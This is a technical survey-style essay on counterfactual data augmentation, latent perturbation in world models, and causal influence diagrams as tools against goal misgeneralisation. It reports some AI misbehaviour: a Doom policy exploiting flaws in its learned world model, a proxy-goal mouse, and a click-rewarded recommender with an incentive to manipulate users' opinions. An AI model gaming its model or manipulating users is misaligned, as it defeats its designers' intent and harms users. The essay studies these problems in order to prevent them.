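Over a whole game any ball may hit any other, so a causal graph that holds at every moment must have an arrow from each ball's present state to every ball's next state. But in a single step, most balls are too far apart to touch. A *local causal model* is the causal model restricted to a chosen set of states and actions. It keeps the arrow from ball $i$ to ball $j$ only if, somewhere in that set, changing ball $i$ alone would change ball $j$'s next state. If the remaining arrows leave the balls in separate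 groups, each group moves the same way whatever the others are doing, so a program can copy its motion from one record into another.

Suppose two balls, each 6 cm wide, roll along a single line, and the records contain three steps (positions in centimetres).

| Step | Red ball | Blue ball | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 → 25 | 150 → 150 | Red rolls, blue rests |
| B | 80 → 85 | 28 → 28 | Red rolls, blue rests |
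| C | 94 → 94 | 100 → 105 | Red strikes blue and stops, blue rolls off |

Combining red's motion from B with blue's from A gives a step in which red rolls from 80 to 85 cm while blue rests at 150 cm. Nobody recorded that step, but it is what would have happened from those starting conditions. Combining red from A with blue from B gives an impossible step, because red would end at 25 cm and blue at 28 cm, and balls of this size would collide before their centres were 3 cm apart. Combining red from A with blue from C also fails, because blue starts rolling from 100 cm with nothing near it, and the new step leaves out the collision that set it moving in C.

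CoDA guards against both failures.

1. Draw two recorded transitions.
2. For each, compute a *mask*, a table of which objects and actions influence which objects in that step, and sort the objects into groups that do not influence one another.
3. Choose a group that stands alone in both transitions. Copy its present state, its next state and any action that belongs to it from the second record into the first.
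4. Compute the mask of the result, and discard the result unless the group still stands alone.
5. Calculate the reward for the new transition and add it to the replay data, the store of past experience from which the policy learns.

The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from moves the current policy did not choose. The copied group must also obey the same rules in both records. Pitis and colleagues imagine an icy room and a dry one. Within either room the floor never varies, so it seems not to affect movement, but a slide recorded on the ice would be unrealistic if copied to the dry floor.

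If 1,000 transitions all split into the same two independent parts, they can be recombined in 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 ways, including the 1,000 originals. In general, $n$ transitions with $m$ independent parts give up to $n^m$ combinations, but usable ones are fewer because step 4 rejects some. The new combinations add no new behaviour, because each ball does something that a ball already did in the original 1,000 transitions.

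Pitis and colleagues took the mask from the simulator, from a rule of thumb, or from a transformer they trained to predict the next state. With the transformer, they estimated what influences what from its attention weights, which show how far each output draws on each input. In one set of tasks, the policy had to bring up to four bouncing shapes to fixed targets. CoDA enlarged the replay data about eightfold, and policies learned faster with it than without it, and fastest with the simulator's mask. Policies did badly when the same transformer generated the next states. Apparently the transformer was better at identifying which shapes affected one another than at predicting where they would go.

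In a version of Pong, the policy had to learn from a fixed set of records. With 25,000 real transitions, it succeeded 13.2 per cent of the time. Adding transitions from a set of learned dynamics models raised this to 18.5 per cent, while adding an equal number of CoDA transitions raised it to 43.8 per cent. With 250,000 real transitions, CoDA made much less difference, raising success from 78.2 to 87.8 per cent with three CoDA transitions for every real one. CoDA also roughly doubled learning speed on two robot-arm tasks, where the mask was simply the rule that objects more than 10 cm apart are independent.

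None of these tasks contains a proxy goal, so the results are evidence about skill.

### The same event with a different action

Another family of methods keeps the situation the same and changes the policy's action, using the abduction, action and prediction procedure from the slippery Tuesday example. *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression* (2026) applies this procedure to ordinary prediction rather than reinforcement learning. It treats the gap between a recorded outcome and the model's prediction as the chance factor, and adds that gap to the prediction for a changed input.

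*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to state transitions. One network predicts the next state from a state, an action and a noise term, and another estimates the noise behind each recorded step. Giving the first network the same state and estimated noise, but a random alternative action, produces the state that would have followed that action, provided that the next state always rises, or always falls, as the noise increases.

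Lu and colleagues tested counterfactual data augmentation on a cart that must balance a pole, using 50 to 250 recorded trials of 20 random steps each. Policies trained on the augmented data received more reward than policies trained on the raw data or with six other methods, especially when there were few trials. They also trained a policy on intensive-care records of 15,656 patients. A learned value function predicted a higher return for this policy than for the physicians' decisions, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that only a real-world experiment could verify the effect.

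*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) introduces counterfactually guided policy search, which infers a whole hidden situation. Buesing and colleagues tested it on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, with each square of the board appearing blank 90 per cent of the time. After an episode of 50 steps, a model infers the original layout from everything the player saw, and the algorithm simulates ten new runs from that layout. Policies trained this way beat policies trained on layouts that a generative model invented from scratch, many of which were unsolvable. However, the setting was favourable, because Buesing and colleagues supplied the true rules of movement and reward and trained the inference model on true layouts that the player never saw.

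*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses demonstrators who acted on information the learner lacks, which can link actions to outcomes they did not cause. Its method makes a pessimistic assumption about outcomes the data does not determine, and it produced more robust policies than methods that ignore the hidden information. *WhatIf* (2026) describes how to check a model's counterfactuals directly in robot manipulation by copying the simulator at a chosen moment, running a different action with the same random seed, and comparing the results.

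For the corner-seeking mouse, these methods keep the cheese where it was in the recorded maze, because Buesing and colleagues define a scenario as everything the agent cannot influence. If the cheese was in the top-left corner of every recorded maze, it stays there in every simulated alternative, so seeking the corner and seeking the cheese still earn the same return. The methods could help if a few recorded mazes had cheese far from the corner. A mouse that ran to the corner in one of those mazes and earned nothing would get ten more runs in the same maze, and some of them might reach the cheese.

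### Moving the target afterwards

Goal relabelling changes the target but keeps the actions and objects the same. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates this with a hockey player whose shot misses to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

The policy receives a goal as input along with the state. After each episode, the algorithm stores every transition with the original goal, then stores it again with a goal that the episode did achieve, such as its final state, and calculates the reward for each. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the policy chooses but not how the environment responds to them. Pitis and colleagues treat this relabelling as a special case of CoDA, in which the goal is a component that never interacts with any other.

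Relabelling can greatly improve learning. In one test, each action flipped one bit in a row, and the reward was −1 until the row matched a target pattern. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion patterns, so a policy that acts at random will almost never reach the target. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* assumes a reward function that works for any goal, and *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) specifies that this must be the true reward function. Even correct rewards may not be enough for a policy to learn the task. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that should push a block to a target. If the robot never touches the block, relabelling makes the block's resting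 place the goal, so the robot receives full reward for doing nothing, and a replay buffer full of such records teaches it little about pushing.

To fix this, they keep mainly the episodes in which the robot's actions influenced the block. They detect an influence by using a learned model to estimate whether the block's observed motion would have been noticeably less probable had the other object not existed. This filter made learning up to four times as efficient in simulated tasks, including robot air hockey and a robot kitchen.

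Unlike splicing, relabelling could produce records of cheese at the bottom right even if no earlier record has cheese there. Suppose that the cheese does not affect the mouse's movement until the mouse reaches it, and that the state includes the cheese's position. When the mouse wanders to the bottom-right corner and finds nothing, a designer can rewrite the record so that the cheese was there all along and the mouse received a reward of 1 on arrival. But if the mouse always finishes at the top left, relabelling with the final state only produces more records of cheese at the top left. The designer would then have to start relabelling early in training, while the mouse still wanders, or choose the new cheese positions independently of where the mouse went.

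### Which splices separate the cheese from the corner?

If a dataset contains 1,000 transitions from mazes with the same walls, and the cheese is always in the top-left corner, swapping the cheese between transitions gives up to a million combinations. The cheese is in the top-left corner in all of them, so the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner still coincide.

Now suppose that ten of the transitions come from a maze with the cheese at the bottom right.

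| Record | Mouse | Cheese | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Steps into the top-left corner | Top left | 1 |
| Run 2 | Crosses the middle of the maze | Bottom right | 0 |
| Mouse from run 1, cheese from run 2 | Steps into the top-left corner | Bottom right | 0, recalculated |

In the spliced record, the mouse reaches the corner, the cheese is elsewhere, and the reward is 0. According to Brown and Young's account of how preferences form, this kind of experience lowers the value of a proxy. If the program had copied the reward from run 1 along with the mouse, the record would have a reward of 1 and would teach the policy to go to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

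Random splicing does not make distant cheese more common, however. Cheese drawn evenly from the store lies at the bottom right 1 per cent of the time, both before and after augmentation. Splicing can combine the ten distant cheeses with all 1,000 mouse movements, giving up to 10,000 such records, so the policy is trained on distant cheese in far more varied circumstances. But a policy that ignores distant cheese still loses only a little on average, and training may still produce one, so the designer has to deliberately draw distant cheese more often.

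CoDA's safety check also limits which examples it can produce. If the mouse eats the cheese on reaching it, reaching it is an interaction, so step 4 will reject a splice that puts cheese on the square where the mouse is about to arrive. CoDA can therefore supply examples in which the mouse gets no reward for reaching the corner, but examples in which it gets a reward for reaching distant cheese have to come from real runs or from relabelling.

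Augmentation is more promising when the proxy is an object. Suppose the cheese always lies on a dish, and the dish stands in a different place in each maze. Combining the cheese from one maze with the dish from another would put them in different places, creating situations that distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the dish, which the recorded data lacked. But the rule that keeps CoDA from producing impossible billiard shots may forbid this combination, because a cheese and a dish that touch can count as a single group. Whether the method can correct the goal may therefore depend on what counts as a separate part.

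### A kitchen with a misleading cabinet

A later robotics method draws that line differently. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, assume that objects rarely influence one another and ask only whether the robot's action influences each object. For object $j$ in situation $s$, they estimate

$$C^j(s) = I(S'_j ; A \mid S = s)$$

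which measures how much knowing the action $A$ improves a prediction of the object's next state $S'_j$. If the action makes no difference, the measure is 0. When it falls below a threshold, the method, called CAIAC, may replace the object with the same object from another record in which the robot was not influencing it either. It can draw each object from a different record, so it would separate a cheese from its dish, at the risk of some physically impossible scenes.

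Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested counterfactual data augmentation in a simulated kitchen with a misleading cue. A sliding cabinet was always open in demonstrations of opening the microwave and always closed in demonstrations of moving the kettle. At test time the cabinet was closed for both tasks, and the policy received the desired task as an input. Every method succeeded at moving the kettle, but the policy trained without augmentation failed to open the microwave. With CoDA it opened the microwave about a fifth of the time, and with CAIAC it did as well as in familiar conditions. They attribute CoDA's result to errors in its learned mask of what influenced what in this larger state, which let through impossible transitions.

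In a wider test with six tasks and randomly altered kitchens, policies trained with CAIAC moved the kettle in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 18 per cent for CoDA and 7 per cent without augmentation. For the microwave, the figures were 75, 7 and 1 per cent. No method exceeded 14 per cent on any of the other four tasks. The researchers suspect that the demonstrations lacked the arm movements needed to start those tasks from the robot's initial position, and rearranging the kitchen would not have added them.

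The cabinet experiment comes closest in this literature to testing goals. During training, a closed cabinet and the instruction to move the kettle always appeared together. If a policy had learned to follow the cabinet and ignore the instruction, it would reach for the kettle at test time even when told to open the microwave. That policy would be competently pursuing the wrong goal, whereas one that reached for the microwave but fumbled because the scene was unfamiliar would have a skill problem. Both would score zero on opening the microwave, but counting how often the failing policy moved the kettle would distinguish them. Armengol Urpí and colleagues measured success at the instructed task, so their result shows robustness to a misleading cue, with a change of goal as one possible explanation.

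*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023), by one of CoDA's inventors, proposes splicing for records that cover too few situations. It uses a separate method for misleading features, which predict well in training and fail later.

### What the records must contain

Splicing can only rearrange recorded data. In *MoCoDA*, Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022) loosen this limit by training a dynamics model whose structure follows the division into parts, then using it to predict what follows from new combinations of states and actions. Unlike CoDA, their method can handle parts that share some causes. But they expect its predictions to be accurate only where each part, together with whatever directly influences it, appears often enough in the recorded data.

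MoCoDA tests the method on a robot that has to sweep two boxes to the same side of a table, using records in which it had only ever swept one. With one learning algorithm, the success rate was 0.7 per cent on the records alone and 38.7 per cent with MoCoDA's added data. Selecting the added data so that the boxes' joint positions were spread evenly raised the rate to 84 per cent. With data from a model that ignored which objects influence which, the rate was only 29.3 per cent, and spreading the positions evenly did not improve it.

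The jump from 38.7 to 84 per cent is relevant to the maze, where rare cheese stays rare unless someone rebalances the data. Pitis and colleagues warn that such imbalances multiply when objects are combined at random. If two objects are each in an unusual position in 1 per cent of the records, only one random combination in 10,000 has both in unusual positions.

Rebalancing can't help if no record shows cheese outside the top-left corner. A designer can still introduce new positions, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did when they let an algorithm move the cheese, but then the designer supplies the knowledge that cheese can be elsewhere and is still the goal there.

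The independence that justifies a splice also lasts only for that one step. *MoCoDA* notes that pool balls that are far apart now may collide later, and that a good player plans for this. A program can therefore copy a distant ball's motion for one step, but not the old estimate of future return, which depends on where all the balls are. In the maze, a critic's high forecast for the corner would be wrong once the cheese moved, and the critic would have to learn a new forecast from the recalculated rewards.

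The first CoDA paper computed those rewards with the true reward function in the task with bouncing shapes, but in Pong it used a reward function learned from the same fixed records. If a learned reward function has learned to reward the corner, it will give the spliced record in the table above a reward of 1, and augmentation will strengthen the proxy.

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (2026) suggests improving the reward itself by adding counterfactual examples, including failed attempts, to the training data of a model that scores robot behaviour. Failures produced by a person guiding the robot's arm gave strong supervision but took a lot of time. Simulated failures and videos of people were nearly as effective in larger numbers, although adding still more did not consistently help. The study covers five tabletop tasks on one kind of robot and measures the quality of the rewards and of the resulting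 policies. For the mouse, the equivalent would be examples of reaching an empty corner, labelled as failures.

Splicing also requires knowing which parts of the state represent each object. Pitis and colleagues worked with states that list the objects separately and left learned latent states to future work. The encoder in a world model such as DreamerV3 may instead spread the cheese's position over many numbers that also encode the walls and the corner. Copying some of those numbers from one maze to another may move part of the cheese, part of a wall, or nothing recognisable.

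## What does perturbing the latent state during training achieve?

To perturb the latent state, a designer adds a vector to it, and the policy trains from the altered state. Unlike splicing, this can be done without knowing which parts of the latent state encode the cheese. What the policy learns depends on how the designer chose the vector and on the reward that follows.

Let $z$ be the whole latent state. To keep the example simple, suppose that two of its numbers give the cheese's column and row in a ten-by-ten maze, so cheese in the top-left corner is $(1, 1)$. Random noise adds a fresh random draw to every number:

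$$z' = z + \sigma\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, the cheese might move to $(1.04, 0.93)$. A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is the change that does the most damage among all changes up to a set size $\rho$:

$$z' = z + \delta^*, \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \rho} L(z + \delta)$$

Here $L$ is a loss such as the model's prediction error, and the condition under the maximum limits the change in each number to $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, the cheese might move to $(1.1, 0.9)$. A chosen push moves the state towards an outcome that the designer has specified:

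$$z' = z + Uc$$

The columns of $U$ are directions in the latent space, and $c$ sets how far to move along each. Pushing the cheese to the bottom-right corner adds 9 to both numbers, giving $(10, 10)$.

### A policy trained in a dream

The experiment in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) revived training inside a world model and showed why a designer might add noise to that model. It used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

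One network learned to compress each image from 10,000 recorded games of random play into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a small, 1,088-parameter policy that survived as long as possible in games simulated from these predictions.

In early experiments, the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the model. It moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing, and when a fireball began to form, it could move so that the fireball vanished. Neither behavior works in the real game. The policy also received the prediction network's internal state as input, which made such flaws easier for training to find.

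Ha and Schmidhuber made the flaws harder to exploit by raising the *sampling temperature*, $\tau$. Their network predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state, and the temperature controls how widely samples from it vary. Raising the temperature therefore perturbs the latent state randomly, in a way shaped by the model's uncertainty. They trained policies at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

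| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, and the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard scored 820. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters did not fire, no matter what the policy did, so the policy scored almost perfectly in the dream but slightly below random play in the real game. At 1.15, the dream was harder than the game, and the policy did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the dream was so hard that the policy learned less, although its results varied less from game to game.

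In the case of the vanishing fireballs, the policy was pursuing survival, as intended, by a method that worked only in the dream. Noise made the method unreliable, so the policy had to learn to dodge. This improved the policy's skill, but it did not correct a case of goal misgeneralisation, because the experiment had no proxy goal that could have diverged from survival.

### Noise and worst cases in recent work

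Later world models also draw their predictions at random. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) notes that Dreamer follows a single sampled latent state in each imagined rollout, and proposes exploring many in parallel so that the policy encounters more possible futures. *PhyLatent* (2026) instead tests its model by adding Gaussian noise to every predicted latent state while a planner searches for actions, and reports that the model supported better planning than a comparison model at every noise level tested.

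Adversarial training can make the world model itself harder to exploit. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied planners that adjust a sequence of actions step by step until the model predicts an outcome close to a target. These planners often found action sequences that reached the target in the model but not in the simulator. To prevent this, Agrawal and colleagues trained the transition rule $f_\theta$ on worst-case changes to the latent state and the action:

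$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\, \delta_a} \big\lVert f_\theta(z_t + \delta_z,\, a_t + \delta_a) - z_{t+1} \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Adversarial training raised the planner's success rate from 68 to 98 per cent in a maze task, from 80 to 96 per cent in a task with a wall, and from 76 to 92 per cent in a pushing task. Retraining the model on the actual outcomes of the planner's actions in the simulator helped only in the maze, where success reached 88 per cent. The paper attributes the advantage of adversarial training to smoother predictions, which leave fewer false optima where the planner can get stuck.

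This formula changes the input but not the target $z_{t+1}$, so the model learns to predict the same future despite the perturbation. That is sensible for small errors, but if $\rho$ were large enough to move the cheese to another square, the model would learn to predict the same future for two different mazes. Agrawal and colleagues found that overly large perturbations can worsen planning.

Other methods train the policy against a pessimistic model. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, start from the problem

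$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\hat T \in \mathcal{M}_\xi} V^{\pi}_{\hat T}$$

The policy $\pi$ maximises its return under the least favourable transition rule $\hat T$ within a distance $\xi$ of the one that best fits the data. An earlier method, RAMBO, approximates this by penalising the model for predicting states of high value. The penalty originally had a weight of only 0.0003. When Qiao and colleagues raised the weight to 0.05 in a simulated running task, the value estimates diverged to very large negative numbers, and at 0.1 training collapsed.

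Qiao and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of distance, the worst transition rule is equivalent to replacing each predicted next state with the lowest-valued state within a radius $\xi$ of it. They approximate that state by sampling points around the recorded next state. If the critic's forecasts for those points range from 0.87 to 0.92, the model learns to predict a next state whose value is about 0.87. The radius directly controls how pessimistic the model is. The method significantly outperformed RAMBO on standard benchmarks. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same maximin aim, but updates the world model to lower the policy's return while the policy learns to raise it. Its policies outperformed those of earlier methods on 12 noisy movement tasks and 3 fusion reactor control tasks.

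If a mouse has learned the wrong goal, pessimism could reinforce it. When the critic predicts a high return near the top-left corner, the "worst" nearby state is one slightly further from that corner. Training against that state would make the mouse reach the corner more reliably despite setbacks.

Adding noise to the reward doesn't correct the goal either. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a standard learning algorithm, reward noise that averages zero leaves the expected policy update unchanged. The noise only makes individual updates more variable, and using more rollouts reduces that variation. A reward predictor that favours the corner will therefore still favour it, on average, with such noise added.

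### Pushing the model towards a chosen future

A designer who wants the policy to meet a particular event can search for a perturbation that produces it. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, do this with video world models, which turn a large vector of random noise $\eta$ into a short film of what might follow a robot's actions. They change the noise rather than the latent state, but the idea is the same. Starting from a random draw, they repeatedly adjust the noise by a step of size $k$:

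$$\eta_{i+1} = \eta_i + k\,\nabla_{\eta_i}\big[C_{\text{event}} + C_{\text{plausible}}\big]$$

To calculate $C_{\text{event}}$, they ask a vision-language model whether the film shows an event such as "the coffee beans spill", and subtract the log-probability of "no" from that of "yes". The other term keeps $\eta$ looking like an ordinary random draw. For the robot-arm model, $\eta$ has 57,600 entries, and a random vector with that many entries almost always has a length close to $\sqrt{57{,}600} = 240$. The term penalises other lengths, as well as patterns that are rare in random noise. In a simpler driving test without this term, the search produced many failures that were impossible under the true dynamics.

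Seo and colleagues used the steered videos to improve a robot policy. They took 40 successful demonstrations of each task and steered the model towards failure in each. In training, they gave a weight of 1 to demonstrations that still succeeded and 0.1 to those that failed. The policy's success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent. It learned to prefer careful actions to ones that had succeeded by luck, which is again an improvement at the intended task.

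The method can't produce events that the world model doesn't support. A driving model with no training on collisions could not generate one even with steering, and a robot model did not generate beans spilling from a closed bag. Likewise, a world model trained only on cheese in the top-left corner may contain no future with cheese elsewhere for the search to find.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, test whether changing a world model's latent state once is enough to start a rollout of a chosen future. In their environment, two discs move around a square arena and bounce off each other and the walls. A recurrent network encodes the scene in 192 numbers. They ask what would have happened if one disc had been moving faster or slower in one direction at step 7. The simulator is deterministic, so it can calculate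 the exact counterfactual for comparison.

1. They show the network 1,024 pairs of scenes, each identical until one velocity changes at step 7, and record the difference between the two latent states.
2. From these differences they extract the $r$ directions that capture most of the change. These directions, the columns of $U_r$, are the *carrier*, and $r$ is its rank.
3. They fit a simple formula that calculates the amounts $c$ from the original positions and velocities and the requested change. It does not use the latent state that the changed scene would have produced.
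4. They add $U_r c$ to the latent state once, then let the network run for 12 steps with no new observations or corrections.

A rollout succeeds only if it has the requested velocity at the start, follows the simulator's trajectory closely, leaves unrelated quantities alone and obeys the simulated physics. A network passes only if at least 80 per cent of its rollouts succeed, both in scenes without collisions and in scenes where the discs originally collided, its typical errors are small, and control patches fail to produce the same result. Liu and Chen required two of three separately trained networks to pass.

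Carriers of rank 1 and 2 failed, while rank 4 passed. Liu and Chen then fixed the procedure and repeated it on three new networks. Two passed, with success rates between 87 and 100 per cent. The third succeeded in 97 per cent of the collision scenes but only 71 per cent of the others. Random patches of the same length failed in all three networks. The same carrier worked for changes to both velocity components of a disc, although they had fitted it only to changes in one.

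A patch along the four directions starts the new future, but Liu and Chen estimate that after one step only about 2 to 3 per cent of the patch's influence remains in those directions. The rest has spread through the other dimensions. So a designer may be able to specify a push with very few numbers even if the model encodes its effects in a complicated way.

The experiment provides evidence about counterfactual rollout, not about goals, because it has no policy or reward and every action is zero. The networks had also trained on edited trajectories like those they later had to produce, which makes the test easier than pushing a model into situations it has never seen.

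The result is also weakest for position, and moving the cheese in the maze would change its position, not its velocity. When Liu and Chen tried to shift a disc's position, the predicted trajectories passed the basic accuracy test, but so did trajectories predicted with random patches or with no patch. The test therefore gave no evidence that the intended patch had worked.

### When a patch leaves the model's normal range

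A trained model normally produces only some of the possible combinations of numbers in its latent state, and a perturbation can create one it wouldn't produce. For example, if the cheese's position also affects the numbers that encode the shortest route, changing only the numbers that encode the position creates a combination that no real maze would produce. The model's later layers may respond to it unpredictably.

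Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that three common methods of editing activations all produce states outside the network's natural range. They illustrate the danger with a small network that sorts states of four numbers into classes A and B. The natural states in class A are $[1,0,1,0]$ and $[0,1,1,0]$, and those in class B are $[0,0,1,0]$ and $[0,0,1,1]$. To turn a B into an A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, $[0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5]$. Applied to the first B, this gives

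$$[0,0,1,0] + [0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,-0.5] = [0.5,\,0.5,\,1,\,-0.5]$$

The patched network now answers A, but only because of one unit in the next layer that is inactive for both natural A states. The unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the result is positive. The result is 0 for both natural A states and 0.5 for the patched state. Grant and colleagues call this route to the answer a hidden pathway. They also show that a patch can seem harmless in one context and change the network's answer in another.

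A patched state can leave the normal range without causing a problem, since the change may lie in directions that later layers ignore or be too small to alter any decision. To reduce the harmful cases, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when they learn which part of the state to patch. The penalty pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that have the desired values. In a synthetic task, this reduced a measure of the distance between patched and natural states from 0.043 to 0.024, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 98 per cent. The patches also worked better on classes left out of the fitting. However, the penalty also discourages harmless departures, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to distinguish them from harmful ones.

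In the maze, the penalty would need natural latent states with the cheese at the bottom right, but a model trained only on corner mazes has none. Patching is also riskier during training, because a policy that practises in patched states may exploit their peculiarities, as the Doom policy exploited the vanishing fireballs. It might learn to seek the cheese only in states that carry traces of a patch. A choice test should therefore use real mazes with no patch.

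### Ignoring the cheese or seeking it

The same change to a latent state can make a policy ignore the cheese or seek it, depending on the reward. Let $R(z, a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in latent state $z$. A designer can perturb what the policy receives but calculate the reward from the original state:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[R(z, a)\big], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z + \delta)$$

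The best action then does not depend on $\delta$, so the policy learns to ignore it. Alternatively, the designer can treat the perturbed state as the real situation and reward the policy accordingly:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[R(z + \delta, a)\big], \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z + \delta)$$

Now the policy does best if it responds to any part of $\delta$ that affects the reward.

Suppose the cheese starts in the top-left corner of every imagined maze, and a designer moves its encoded position to the bottom right in half of them. Reaching the rewarded place earns 1, ignoring discounting.

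| Where the reward is after the push | Average return for following the encoded cheese | Average return for running to the top-left corner |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the top-left corner | 0.5 | 1 |
| At the bottom right, with the cheese | 1 | 0.5 |

If the reward stays in the corner, the push gives the mouse a false reading of where the cheese is, and training favours a mouse that ignores it. Training favours a mouse that seeks the cheese if the reward is at the bottom right, because every pushed maze then distinguishes seeking the cheese from going to the corner.

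Noise usually teaches a policy to ignore the features it perturbs, because researchers usually leave the reward or the target unchanged. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to make a policy tolerate changes in how a scene looks by adding noise to the output of its image encoder, along the directions in which that output varies most during training. If the cheese moved around during training, one of those directions might encode its position, and enough noise along it would teach the mouse to rely less on the cheese. But random changes to a feature can also teach a policy to rely on it if the reward moves with that feature, as it did when Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese to random squares.

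The timing of the push also matters. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* that changing a rollout's starting state affects which situations a policy practises in, but not which action is best in each. Changing the transition rule, however, can change the best action. A push at the start is enough to correct the corner-seeking mouse, because going to the bottom right was always the best response when the cheese was there. If the mouse could choose the push, the push would become an extra action, as in superpower training.

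In a system like Dreamer, pushing the latent state can change the reward automatically, because the reward predictor takes the latent state as input. But if the predictor has learned to predict reward for reaching the corner, a push meant to make the mouse care about the cheese trains the mouse to ignore it. The designer therefore has to check the predictor on pushed states before training on them, or supply the reward directly.

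## Can cutting causal links in the world model change what a policy has reason to control?

Splicing records and pushing latent states change which situations a policy encounters. A designer can also keep the situations the same and change which of their consequences count towards the return. If a policy gets a higher return by shoving someone out of its way, training will favour shoving. The designer can cut the link between the shove and the return in the model where the policy trains or plans, so that shoving no longer raises the return there.

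### Which variables are worth controlling?

A designer can find the links by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines this as a graph whose nodes are decisions, utilities and other variables. An arrow means one variable directly influences another, and an arrow into a decision means the agent observes that variable before choosing.

For the mouse, let $A$ be its choice of route, $M$ its position, $K$ the cheese's position, $R$ the reward, and $F$ the footprints it leaves in the dust:

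$$K \to A \to M \to R, \qquad K \to R, \qquad A \to F$$

An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ is a reason for an optimal policy to influence $X$ because doing so raises its return. Formally, the incentive exists if, under every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid o\,\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal{U} \mid o\,\big]$$

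Here $o$ is what the agent observes and $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility. $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is what the utility would be if $X$ took the value that $d$ would give it, while everything else followed from the policy's own choice.

Suppose the best route earns 0.94, and let $d$ be standing still. If we replace the mouse's position $M$ with the position it would have had by standing still, the return falls to 0, so there is an incentive on $M$. No route moves the cheese, so $K_d = K$, and replacing $K$ with $K_d$ leaves the return at 0.94. Replacing the footprints with a clean floor also leaves it at 0.94.

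Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through $X$, to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot change $X$ or $X$ cannot change the utility, so the two sides of the formula must be equal. To prove the other direction, they construct functions that produce an incentive in any graph with such a path. A path therefore shows that an incentive is possible, but whether a particular system has one, and how strong it is, depends on quantities that the graph omits.

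The mouse would benefit from choosing where the cheese lies, but it has no incentive to control $K$ because no arrow runs from $A$ to $K$. Giving the mouse the ability to move the cheese would add that arrow, whereas the edits discussed here remove arrows. The mouse changes the footprints on every run without any incentive to do so, and a policy can likewise do harm without an incentive to do it.

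Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence later clicks, so the system may gain by making users more emotional and therefore more predictable. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. Changed opinions then no longer affect the reward, but the system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like. The model's predictions must exclude the effects of earlier posts, or changed opinions will affect the reward again.

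### Holding a delicate variable at its default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this kind of redesign into a general method. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it meets two conditions:

- *Subtle*: it is hard to specify a reward for it.
- *Manipulable*: deliberate attempts to influence it can easily cause harm.

They give five reasons why a variable may be subtle. There may be no ethical ranking of its values, as with political beliefs. The designers may be unable to describe the ranking, or the policy may be able to disable whatever enforces it. The law may forbid rewarding the variable, as with the market price of an asset, or the designers may want to leave the variable to another part of a larger system.

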